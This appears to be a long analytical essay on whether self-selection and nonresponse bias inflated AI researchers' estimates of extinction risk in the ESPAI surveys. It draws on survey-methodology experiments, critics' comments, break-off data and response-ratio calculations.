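Comparing groups within the 2023 round avoids the problem of changes between rounds. Grace expects recognition of the organisers to be more common among people who took their first degree in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia, and more common in industry than in academia. If recognition explained the high estimates, groups less likely to recognise the organisers should give lower estimates. But on the questions about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for people who studied in North America, 5% for those who studied in Europe, and 10% for those who studied in Asia. The medians for industry and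 academia were both 5%.

The Asian result is the most striking because it is the opposite of what recognition would produce. The evidence is weaker because nobody measured recognition, so the ranking of the groups is only a guess. Opinions could also differ between regions for unrelated reasons. For instance, recognition might have raised the North American median from 3% to 5%, while researchers who studied in Asia were already more worried. The comparison makes it unlikely that recognition alone produced the 5%, but it does not show that recognition had no effect.

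Expanding the survey from two venues to six provides another check, because researchers who published only at the four new venues were less likely to have seen an earlier invitation. Their opinions were similar to the others', which suggests that people who remembered a previous round did not skew the results much. However, the detailed comparison that Grace and colleagues published covers the dates of AI milestones, not the chance of extinction. Researchers at the new venues may also have recognized the survey from news coverage.

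Grace's most direct evidence comes from the 2024 round, in which four people mentioned "Katja" in their written comments and two of them said they were familiar with her. She also usually recognises a very small fraction of the respondents' names, and friends sometimes mention that they have taken the survey.

Four is a minimum, because respondents who recognised an organiser had no particular reason to mention it in a comment. Comments also come only from people who took part, so the count provides almost no evidence about whether recognising an organiser deterred people from responding.

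Ties to the AI safety community may attract some respondents. Grace says people in that community often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. She thinks members of this community probably respond more often than other researchers, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much, which is a claim about the respondents' backgrounds rather than about the emails.

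### The critics' case

Some AI researchers distrust the survey because of who runs and funds it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more people are reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Critics like her worry that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

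Such doubts can affect participation in different ways, as the experiences of three invited researchers show. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as in previous years, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

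Dietterich is an example of the deterrence that could inflate the ESPAI's figure, but it was the questions that put him off, and he liked some of them. Van Erven answered the survey and later regretted it, so its respondents include critics. Mitchell stayed away partly because she did not know the senders, which is evidence against the idea that people are deterred mainly because they recognize them. Three people who spoke to a journalist cannot show which reaction is most common.

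Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a serious concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She pointed out that she had written at length about arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and said that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think. She has also argued that the organisers have little reason to please their funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. To reduce nonresponse bias, the organisers paid respondents about $100,000, which was much of the survey's funding.

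These are good reasons to doubt that anyone skewed the survey on purpose, but they don't fully answer the critics. Honest organisers with a strong interest in extinction risk may still choose questions that others would not, and that objection would apply even if all 18,459 people had answered. The organisers' sincerity also doesn't determine how recipients react. A researcher who distrusts effective altruism will decide whether to respond based on the survey's reputation, and is unlikely to read an explanation of its finances first.

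Grace accepts that some people avoid the survey for reasons connected with their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested to her that they might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks this is too high. In 2023, 10% would have been nearly 1,600 people, or 8.5% of everyone with a working address. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%. The mean would fall from 9% to a little over 8%, and the median would still be 5%.

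## Does a longer survey leave only the interested?

A survey's topic or sponsor may attract some people and repel others, but its length is a burden to nearly everyone. A longer survey should therefore get fewer responses, and the people most willing to answer it should be those who care about the subject.

A longer survey can lose some people and keep others, even if the extra time lowers everyone's sum by the same amount. The invented researchers Ana, Ben and Clara all took part when a payment came with the progress letter. Suppose the same letter also says that the survey takes an hour, which lowers each sum by 3. Ana and Clara still take part, but Ben, who is indifferent, drops below the threshold, and the mean rises from 7% to 8.5%.

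As with vague wording, the mean in a larger population depends on the ratio between the groups' response rates. In the earlier case, 90 of 400 concerned researchers and 60 of 600 dismissive ones answered, giving a mean of 10%. If a longer survey lowered each group's response rate by five percentage points, 70 concerned and 30 dismissive researchers would remain, and the mean would rise to 11.5%. If it instead reduced each group's respondents by a third, 60 and 40 would remain, and the mean would still be 10%.

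### Starting and finishing

Announcing a survey's length can affect whether people start it, while the actual length affects whether they finish. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) cites several studies in which length did not affect participation in web surveys when recipients weren't told the length, and others in which announcing a longer time lowered the response rate.

Understating a survey's length may only delay the loss of respondents. Crawford, Couper and Lamias, in *Web Surveys* (2001), invited more than 4,500 University of Michigan students to a survey on affirmative action and varied the length they announced. According to Heerwegh and Loosveldt's *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Personalization, Survey Length Statements* (2006), significantly fewer students started when told the survey would take 20 minutes than when told 8 to 10. But those who started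 expecting 20 minutes were less likely to break off, so the final response rates were similar.

In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people invited to a web survey in Croatia that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The shares who started were 75%, 65% and 62%. The first extra ten minutes reduced participation more than the second, perhaps because 20 minutes was already enough to deter most people who dislike long surveys. However, the people invited had opted in to surveys, so they were much more willing to take part than researchers who receive an unexpected email.

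Some organisers avoid saying how long a survey will take. Heerwegh and Loosveldt told half of a sample of Belgian students that a survey would take 20 to 25 minutes and the other half that it was "as short as possible". The response rates were 57% and 59%, and the difference could easily be chance. Being vague about the length seems to do little to raise the response rate, at least among students surveyed by their own university.

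### Length and interest in one experiment

The most relevant experiment varied both length and topic. Marcus, Bosnjak and colleagues (2007), in *Compensating for low topic interest and long surveys*, emailed 2,152 owners of personal websites in German. They told some owners that the survey was about the motives and personality of people who run such websites, a topic they expected to interest the owners. They told the others that it was about psychological aspects of internet use. The questionnaire had either 91 items, with an announced length of 10 to 20 minutes, or 359 items, with an announced length of 30 to 60 minutes.

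| Feature | Version | Share who completed the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Personal website owners | 30.3% |
| Topic | Internet use | 19.0% |
| Length | 10–20 minutes | 30.8% |
| Length | 30–60 minutes | 18.6% |

Both effects were large. If interested people are less deterred by length, the interesting topic should also have mattered more in the long survey than in the short one. Its effect on the odds of a response was 1.17 times as large in the long survey, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 1.78, so the topic may have mattered equally at both lengths or even less in the long survey.

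The study did not find the predicted interaction, but this is not strong evidence against it. Marcus and colleagues did not list it among their hypotheses and included it only in a final check of their results. They did find another interaction that leverage-saliency theory predicts. Offering people feedback on their personality scores raised response from 16.7% to 23.5% when the topic was dull, but made no significant difference when it was interesting. A similarly strong interaction between topic and length would probably have shown up too, but a weaker one could have been missed.

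A longer survey could still tilt the sample slightly further toward interested people, even if the interesting topic raised the odds of responding by the same factor at both lengths. Suppose that factor were 1.87, the overall estimate. Response rates would then be about 24% for the dull topic and 37% for the interesting one in the short survey, and about 14% and 23% in the long one. The gap would narrow from 13 points to 9, but the interesting topic would attract 1.7 times as many people as the dull one, up from 1.5 times.

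Marcus and colleagues varied the topic rather than measuring how interested each person was. An enthusiast and an indifferent person who receive the same email may differ more than two randomly assigned groups who receive different emails. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of announced and actual length, because the people who expected a long survey received one.

A telephone experiment also gives little support to the idea that interesting content makes up for length. In *It's About Time*, Ward, Welch and colleagues (2017) tested versions of an American survey of parents about their children's vaccinations. When interviewers said it would take 10 minutes, 86% of eligible households completed the interview, compared with 75% for the standard version, which they said would take 15 or 20. Two other versions, both described as taking 15 minutes, included questions about parents'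 own views on vaccines, because interviewers had said parents enjoyed these questions. Completion was 80% when the questions came early and 82% when they came late, so asking them early did not help. However, nobody had measured whether parents found them interesting.

The vaccination survey's organisers adopted the short version in 2012, and a later analysis detected no change in its overall bias. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether shortening a survey improves its results. But the analysis compares different years, and vaccination records may depend less on interest in the subject than opinions about AI do.

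### Longer surveys and busier people

A newer experiment tested surveys much longer than the ESPAI. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) report writing to 4,000 Austrian households in 2021 to announce a survey that would take either 35 or 50 minutes. The response rate was 37.8% for the shorter survey and 33.6% for the longer one. The two samples did not differ noticeably in age, sex, education, employment or citizenship, and about the same share of people stopped partway through.

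A survey could lose people who find its subject boring and still keep the same mix of ages, and Hanson and colleagues did not compare the two groups' interest in the topics. Every household also received €5 in advance and the promise of a voucher. Still, adding 15 minutes reduced the number of respondents by only about a ninth, which limits how much the mix of people who answered could have changed.

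Small differences in stated length hardly seem to matter for short surveys. In *Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code*, Lugtig and Luiten (2021) varied the length stated in letters for a Dutch consumer confidence survey that took a median of eight minutes. The survey was started by 46% of people when the letter said 5 minutes, 43% when it said 10, 43% when it said "short" and 45% when it gave no length. These differences were not statistically significant. In the gun control experiment, announcing 20 minutes instead of 5 lowered response by less than five percentage points.

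Academics might react more strongly, since they are busy and receive many requests. According to Lugtig and Luiten, *The Effect of Invitation Design on Web Survey Response Rates* (2012), an experiment with 15,652 university staff and students, found a difference of six percentage points between announcing a length of 10 minutes and announcing 30. In *Effect of Design Elements on Response and Breakoff Rates in Web Surveys*, Mavletova and Maloshonok (2013) invited 2,898 faculty members at a Russian university, as well as students and administrative staff, and told them the survey would take either about 10 or about 20 minutes. The only overall effect of announced length they report is that students who expected 20 minutes broke off less often.

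The Russian result is particularly relevant because only about 10% of the faculty completed the survey, a rate even lower than the ESPAI's. The questionnaire actually took a median of 23 minutes, and 29% of those who started it broke off. Even so, Mavletova and Maloshonok report no overall difference among faculty between the two announcements. But the survey was about life at the respondents' own university, so it probably interested them differently than a stranger's questions about AI would.

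Length could also select for spare time rather than interest. A professor fascinated by the future of AI may not have a free half-hour, while a student who cares little about it may have plenty of time. If busy researchers hold similar views on AI risk to those with more time, losing them would lower the response rate without biasing the result.

### How the ESPAI stays short

According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the ESPAI's organisers kept their first survey, in 2016, to 12 minutes partly to limit self-selection by researchers with strong views. They also promised confidentiality and offered a financial reward, so nobody can tell how much the survey's brevity contributed to limiting self-selection.

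Grace and colleagues keep the survey short by giving each person a random subset of the questions. In 2023, they wanted forecasts for 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, and each forecast required three numbers. Each respondent received only four tasks, and so entered 12 numbers rather than 117. Other parts of the questionnaire used the same method, which helps explain the median completion time of about 16 minutes.

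Questions are assigned at random, so giving each respondent only a subset adds no self-selection, but it does increase random error. Each task received about 250 forecasts, so a percentage near 50% would have a margin of error of about six points, compared with two if all 2,778 respondents had answered. The organisers accepted the larger margin of error to reduce self-selection bias, whose size they cannot calculate.

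Splitting the questionnaire did not raise response in two experiments on other surveys. Hanson and colleagues describe a test in the 2017 European Values Study, in which people who received a random part of the questionnaire responded at about the same rate as people who received all of it. In another experiment, asking people to complete a 30-minute survey in two separate 15-minute parts lowered response. The ESPAI's subsets may still raise response, because the full set of questions would have been extremely tedious.

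The survey's actual length probably caused little selection in 2023, since 95% of respondents finished. Announced length can affect only people who read the announcement or remember an earlier round. For them, $50 for 16 minutes is almost $190 an hour, so the time may have seemed little to ask. In the German experiment, by contrast, entry into a draw for two €25 vouchers did not improve response to the long survey.

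The extra four minutes are also unlikely to explain much of the fall in the ESPAI's response rate from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. If each added minute lowered the response rate by the same proportion as it did between 10 and 20 minutes in the Croatian survey, lengthening the ESPAI from 12 to 16 minutes would have lowered its rate from 21% to about 20%.

### When taking part takes months

Some forecasting projects ask for hours of work, which should select much more strongly for people interested in the topic. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and experts spent months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts, 4.75% among its specialists in existential risk,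 and 0.38% among its superforecasters.

The AI experts' figure is below the ESPAI's 5%, so a large time commitment does not always produce a more alarming result. But the ESPAI's question had no deadline and included extremely bad outcomes other than extinction, which should make its figure higher. The tournament's organisers also sought out particular kinds of people. Its results show that people who disagree strongly about AI risk can be willing to spend months on the subject, as Ana and Clara might be, but not who would have joined a shorter tournament.

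### How much 16 minutes could matter

Grace and colleagues do not report randomising the survey's length, so any estimate of its effect on AI researchers has to rely on data from other populations. The German experiment, which announced its long survey as taking about half an hour more than its short one, allows a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that concerned researchers react to extra length as the website owners did with the interesting topic, that dismissive researchers react as the owners did with the dull one, and that each extra minute has the same effect.

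In the example where self-selection raises the mean from 7% to 10%, cutting a 16-minute survey to 5 minutes would then lower the mean to about 9.8%. It would fall to 9.2% at the upper end of the confidence interval and rise slightly at the lower end. These estimates assume that the dismissive researchers are the ones who find the subject boring. If many of them care about it as Clara does, the mean could move even less.

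## Do the responses show that concerned researchers selected themselves?

Most of the experiments described so far involved other groups and other topics. The ESPAI data bear more directly on this question, but the survey's critics and organisers disagree about what they show.

Margaret Mitchell, who ignored the 2023 invitation, told Scientific American that requests like this tend to get answers from people who don't get much email and people "keen to have their voices heard", and so from more junior people. She worried that the answers would contain less wisdom, not that too many would come from concerned researchers, and people who are keen to be heard could hold either view of AI risk.

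She was partly right about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and women, people in industry and, to a lesser extent, people in Asia were also underrepresented. But the most cited respondents held much the same opinions as everyone else. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 56% of those with 10,000 or more. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, so having too few of them in the sample could have raised the ESPAI's figure slightly.

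Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. That is a separate problem from self-selection, and better wording would not fix it, because people who never receive an invitation cannot choose whether to respond.

Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A reader with the user name lilly argued that concerned researchers may be overrepresented. Many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, lilly wrote, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered it differently. A coauthor replied that the team had not told recipients the topic that specifically. Lilly agreed that the vague wording was the right choice, but thought that a response rate of 15% still left too much room for bias.

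The author's reply does not cover researchers who guessed the survey's subject, or the possibility that people who enjoy thinking about the future of AI are also more worried about it.

Another commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* called the ESPAI's median an upper bound on the true median. That would follow only if self-selection favoured concerned researchers overall, which is disputed. In an earlier discussion, *2022 AI expert survey results*, one participant doubted that any data on selection bias existed and could not think of a good way to measure it, but the 2023 round allows several indirect tests.

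### Opening the survey and leaving

Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. The third page was the first to mention extinction, and it also contained the compulsory question about long-run outcomes. A researcher who was dismissive of AI risk and clicked through out of curiosity would therefore have first seen extinction mentioned on a page that required an answer.

AI Impacts thinks that many of the 492 people who left probably did so before the third page, and concludes that their leaving could have caused little bias. That is plausible, since people also close surveys because they are busy or opened the link by accident. About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered the question on long-run outcomes gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, though, where all 492 people who left would have given less than 5%, that share would fall from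 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%.

This worst case is very unlikely, because it requires nearly everyone who left to be dismissive. If as few as about 35 of the 492 would have given 5% or more, the median would not change. The mean is easier to move, but it would fall only from 9% to about 7.6% even if all 492 would have answered zero.

The test's greater weakness is that it covers only the 492, who make up 3% of the nonrespondents with working addresses. The rest never opened the survey, so there is no survey data to show why they didn't respond.

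### Starting the survey and leaving halfway

AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and seems to count respondents as having finished if they saw the last question. By these definitions, 95% of respondents finished in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

Of the 128 people who broke off in 2023, 74 left before answering the compulsory question about long-run outcomes and 54 left after answering it. Grace and colleagues report that everyone who saw the question answered it, which would mean that no respondent left because of it. But if the software recorded a page as seen only when someone submitted it, a person who closed the browser in annoyance at the question would not count as having seen it.

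Either way, only 5% of those who started broke off. AI Impacts calculates the effect if they were exactly the least concerned people in the sample. For every 100 people who started, 95 remained, and the median person of the original 100 would be about 45th from the bottom of those 95. The true median would then be at roughly the 47th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still an answer of 5%. If the least concerned 5% of those who reached the end had also skipped the second question on extinction, the true median for that question would be at about the 45th percentile, also an answer of 5%.

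Break-off therefore cannot have produced the ESPAI's median. AI Impacts also argues that few researchers can have avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction. It reasons that if many had, then many of those who started without expecting such questions should have left when they reached them, and hardly anyone did.

This is a reasonable argument, but it compares two different decisions. A researcher can delete the invitation email in a second, while one who reaches the question on extinction has already done some of the work and expects a $50 reward. The subject could easily be unpleasant enough to stop someone from starting the survey but not from finishing it. Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it, which shows that someone can object to the questions and still answer them.

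Completion rates also provide no evidence about whether the topic attracted concerned researchers. Concerned researchers who opened the survey because the subject interested them would be especially likely to finish it, so the completion rate would look just as good even if the sample contained twice as many of them as it should.

If most of the people who quit the 2022 survey partway through were dismissive of AI risk, then the 2023 survey, which kept nearly everyone who started it, should have produced lower estimates of risk.

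| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes | Mean 14%, median 5% | Mean 9%, median 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean 15.7%, median 5% | Mean 16.2%, median 5% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean 20.5%, median 10% | Mean 19.4%, median 10% |

Break-off cannot explain the whole fall in the mean for long-run outcomes, because only 179 of the 738 respondents in 2022 gave no answer to that question. Even if all 179 had answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above 9%.

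The two questions about extinction or disempowerment came at the end of the survey, where people quitting partway should have affected the results most, yet the mean answers hardly changed. This is mild evidence that the people who quit in 2022 were not especially dismissive of the risk. Only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, so each mean had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Researchers may also have grown more worried during 2023, which could have hidden a drop in the means caused by more of the dismissive respondents finishing the survey.

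### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

The organisers also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of the five possible answers came with an example: "very little" (no memory of thinking about the subject), "a little" (a few conversations in which it came up), "a moderate amount" (occasional reading about it), "a lot" (views of one's own) and "a great deal" (a particular interest in it).

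Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% did so on a similar question about when such machines might arrive. Grace and colleagues conclude that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue cannot have been a large share of respondents. AI Impacts uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety, since those people would almost certainly report a particular interest in the subject.

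A small group can still be overrepresented. Suppose that only 3% of the invited researchers, about 550 people, had a particular interest in these social impacts. For them to make up 10.3% of the respondents, about half of them would have to answer, compared with 14% of everyone else. The 10.3% therefore does not show that interested researchers responded at a normal rate. The organisers would also need to know how common such an interest is among AI researchers in general.

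The figure does limit how much enthusiasts could have shifted the results. If all of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, removing them would reduce the share of such answers from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The share giving at least 10% could fall further, from 38% to as low as 31%.

Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 respondents, about 40% of the total, had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". If that count is right, many respondents already had views on the subject, even though few called it a particular interest.

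The strongest evidence from this question comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. AI Impacts found that their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of its subject, and they are less likely to have heard of the ESPAI or its organisers. In terms of leverage-saliency theory, AI risk should have little leverage for them, so their answers should contain less of the bias that the critics suspect.

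This makes it hard to argue that the median was 5% because many very worried researchers responded. But two groups with the same median can still differ a good deal. About a fifth of all the answers on extremely bad outcomes were at least 5% but below 10%, and presumably most of those were exactly 5%. With so many answers at about 5%, the median would be 5% in a group where 51% of people gave 5% or more, and also in a group where 69% did.

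Estimates seem to rise with prior thought. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, and 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. On the question about long-run outcomes, both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%.

Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the people who had thought more about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. These percentages cannot be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, and Grace and colleagues give it as 5%. The percentages would also mean that about 1,000 answers were above 10%. That is nearly all such answers in the survey, and would leave almost none for the more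 than 900 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. The difference between 5% and 9% is a safer guide.

That difference may arise because thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more, as Grace and colleagues point out. Self-selection could also produce it. If the subject has more influence on whether people respond when they have already thought about it, the concerned members of that group may be especially likely to answer and the dismissive ones especially likely to decline. This would raise the group's median even if thinking about the risk changed no one's opinion. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

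The comparison also has a deeper limitation, because prior thought is not the same as opinion. Take the earlier example of 400 concerned researchers who put the risk at 16% and 600 dismissive ones who put it at 1%. Suppose that 320 of the concerned and 480 of the dismissive have thought little about the subject, and that 22.5% of concerned researchers and 10% of dismissive ones respond, however much they have thought. The respondents who have thought little would then be 72 concerned and 48 dismissive researchers, with a mean estimate of 10%. The mean for all respondents would also be 10%. The two figures would agree, but both would be too high by the same amount, because the true mean is 7% both for researchers who have thought little and for all researchers.

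Some people who have hardly thought about AI risk could still be attracted or put off by the subject. A researcher who decided in ten seconds that extinction by AI is science fiction may find a survey on it ridiculous, while another who heard one alarming conversation at a conference may be curious to learn more. Their reactions are probably weaker on average than those of people who have argued about AI risk for years, and the vague invitation should have reduced the effect further for most of them.

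Evidence that many respondents had barely considered the subject also supports a different criticism, made by Thomas Dietterich, who told Scientific American that he doubted most people answering such surveys were doing a careful risk analysis. If the 5% came mainly from people who had never given the matter much thought, it could accurately reflect opinion in the field and still be a poor forecast.

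### Sceptics in the sample

Many respondents expressed sceptical views on the other questions, which would be unlikely if concerned researchers had dominated the survey. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". When asked about the best speed for AI progress over the next five years, 38% of respondents preferred faster progress than the current rate and 35% preferred slower progress.

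Some of these people may have been thinking of misunderstandings among the public rather than among researchers. A person can also believe that most worries about AI are confused and still give extinction a 5% chance. But the answers are quite unlike what one would expect from an audience that gathered out of concern about AI, such as the one at the Harvard event. Many sceptics took part in the ESPAI, although this does not show that they did so in proportion to their numbers.

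The same 671 people also estimated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outperform humans at every task. Only 10% thought they disagreed a lot, and 44% said not much. A group with unusual views might be expected to report more disagreement. This is weak evidence against self-selection, though, because people often assume that others share their views, and the question was about timing rather than danger.

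### Why some researchers refuse

The ESPAI's figure could be too high even if concerned researchers were not especially keen to answer, because dismissive researchers might have refused more often. Questions about how much respondents had already thought about the topic can't show this, since people who refuse the survey don't answer them. The best evidence would be the refusers' own reasons, but very few have given any.

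Of the 12 people who told the organisers in 2024 why they were declining, two feared the consequences of such research. One worried that it would lead to too much caution over AI, and the other that it would lead people to neglect harm AI may already be doing. Neither sounds like someone who gives extinction a high probability. If both would have given low estimates, their refusals raised the ESPAI's figure.

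Two out of 12 is 17%, but even if the 12 were a random sample of everyone who declined, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. People with a strong objection also have more reason to explain it than people who are busy, which would make 17% too high.

The estimate could also be too low. AI Impacts points out that people who say they "don't have time" might have found the time if they were more worried about AI. Their answer can be honest, but counting only stated objections would miss this difference of opinion, which could be much more common than outright protest.

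### An older survey and its silent experts

Müller and Bostrom recorded a more explicit refusal in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They emailed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and their letter disclosed more than the ESPAI's invitations do. In the version for the most cited authors, they said they would use the results in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They also anticipated that sceptics might stay away, and asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise futile or misguided.

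This did not persuade Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had published a well-known critique of AI in 1972 and had been a keynote speaker at a conference Müller organised. He replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom call this a characteristic response.

Dreyfus is a clear example of someone who refused because of his opinion about the subject. He objected mainly to the idea that such machines might arrive soon, but someone who rejects that idea would probably also have given a low estimate of the danger.

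The response rates suggest that his case was not isolated, or at least that worry and willingness to answer were correlated. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups and asked each person to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, much as the ESPAI does.

| Group | Invited | Responded | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
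| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate. As a result, the most worried group made up only 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers. Weighting the group means by the number of respondents gives an overall mean of about 17%, close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom published. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives about 12%.

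The response rates may have differed for reasons other than opinion. The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, while most people in the other two probably did not know them, and Müller and Bostrom think the response rates reflect this. If so, knowing the organisers would make people both more likely to answer and more worried. Weighting by group corrects for that, but not for differences within a group between people who answered and people who did not.

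To investigate that difference, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors. They sent each one a personal email pressing for a response and explaining that it would help the researchers understand bias. They left out the group from the conferences on artificial general intelligence because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction. They could not follow up with the Greek group because they had contacted it through a mailing list and did not know who had answered.

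Three of the 28 replied. Müller and Bostrom compared these three people's forecasts of when machines would be able to do most human jobs with those already collected from the same groups. The two highly cited authors expected a 50% chance of such machines 25 years earlier than their group's median and 47 years earlier than its mean. The one person from the philosophy conference expected it nine years earlier than that group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expect such machines later, but acknowledged three people are too few for a confident judgement.

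The reported comparison covers only timing, so it gives no direct evidence about estimates of risk. Someone can expect powerful machines soon and consider them harmless. The three people who answered after a personal request may also have been more like the original respondents than like the 25 who still did not answer. Anyone else who shared Dreyfus's objection was probably among those 25.

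## How large could the effect be, and what experiment would measure it?

Nobody knows how much more readily concerned researchers answered the 2023 ESPAI than dismissive ones, but it is easy to calculate how a given difference would change the results. The calculations below are only illustrations because their most important number is a guess.

Divide everyone invited into people who hold some view, such as that extremely bad outcomes have at least a 5% chance, and people who do not. Let s be the share of respondents who hold the view. Let R be the response ratio, which is the response rate of those who hold the view divided by the response rate of those who do not. The share of all invited people who hold it is then

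s / (s + R(1 − s))

To see why, suppose that people without the view respond at rate q, so people with it respond at rate Rq. Each respondent without the view then represents 1/q invited people, and each respondent with it represents 1/(Rq). Adding up the invited people each group represents, and multiplying everything by Rq, gives the formula. Equivalently, the odds of holding the view among everyone invited are the odds among respondents divided by R.

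### How much it takes to move the median

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 42% gave less, a ratio of 1.38. If R was also 1.38, exactly half of the invited researchers would have given at least 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, 17.4% of the more worried half would have answered and 12.6% of the less worried half, or about 1,600 people against 1,160. If R was larger than 1.38, the median among all invited researchers would be below 5%.

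| Response ratio R | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no selection) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 54% | 34% |
| 1.4 | just under 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |

A gap of five percentage points in response rates is small, so the 5% median is fairly sensitive to who responds. The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is much less sensitive. Even if worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, nearly a quarter of the field would still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

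R can differ between the two columns because they divide people at different points. Suppose everyone who gave less than 10% responded at the same rate, and those who gave 10% or more responded at 1.4 times that rate. Then 53% of the field would be at 5% or more, and the median would not change. The ratio would have to be about 1.73 to bring that share down to half.

Another of the ESPAI's medians is far more sensitive to who responds. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, but only 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher. A response ratio of 1.04 is enough to lower that share to 50%, and with 661 answers, random error alone could do the same.

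If dismissive researchers instead answered the survey in order to object, as one version of the invented Clara would, R is below 1 and the published figures are too low. If dismissive researchers were twice as likely to answer as worried ones, 55% of the field would give at least 10%. The true median would reach 10% if researchers with estimates below 10% answered about 1.6 times as often as the rest, with response rates of 18.6% and 11.4%. Raising the median to 10% therefore requires a stronger imbalance than lowering it below 5%.

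### Is a ratio of 1.4 plausible?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in the comments on AI Impacts' forum post about the 2023 results. He noted that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share giving at least a 10% chance would be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% in the survey. He thought a ratio of three, or even two, was implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and gave no obvious reason for such strong selection. If an opinion so loosely connected to the invitation could double response, many other characteristics should have effects just as big, but response can't vary enough for all of them to do so.

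His own guess, based on the largest demographic differences in the survey, was a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction, which would turn 40% into 30% or 50%. A ratio of that size is mostly reassuring for the share giving at least 10%, but it would be enough to pull the median below 5%, which takes a ratio of only 1.38.

Women were 66% as common among the 2023 respondents as among nonrespondents, so men answered about 1.5 times as often as women. In the 2016 round, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of a sample of nonrespondents. At that survey's response rate, men answered about 1.8 times as often. Nobody designed either invitation to appeal to men, so ratios of this size can evidently arise by accident among AI researchers, though that doesn't show that opinion about AI risk produces a ratio this large.

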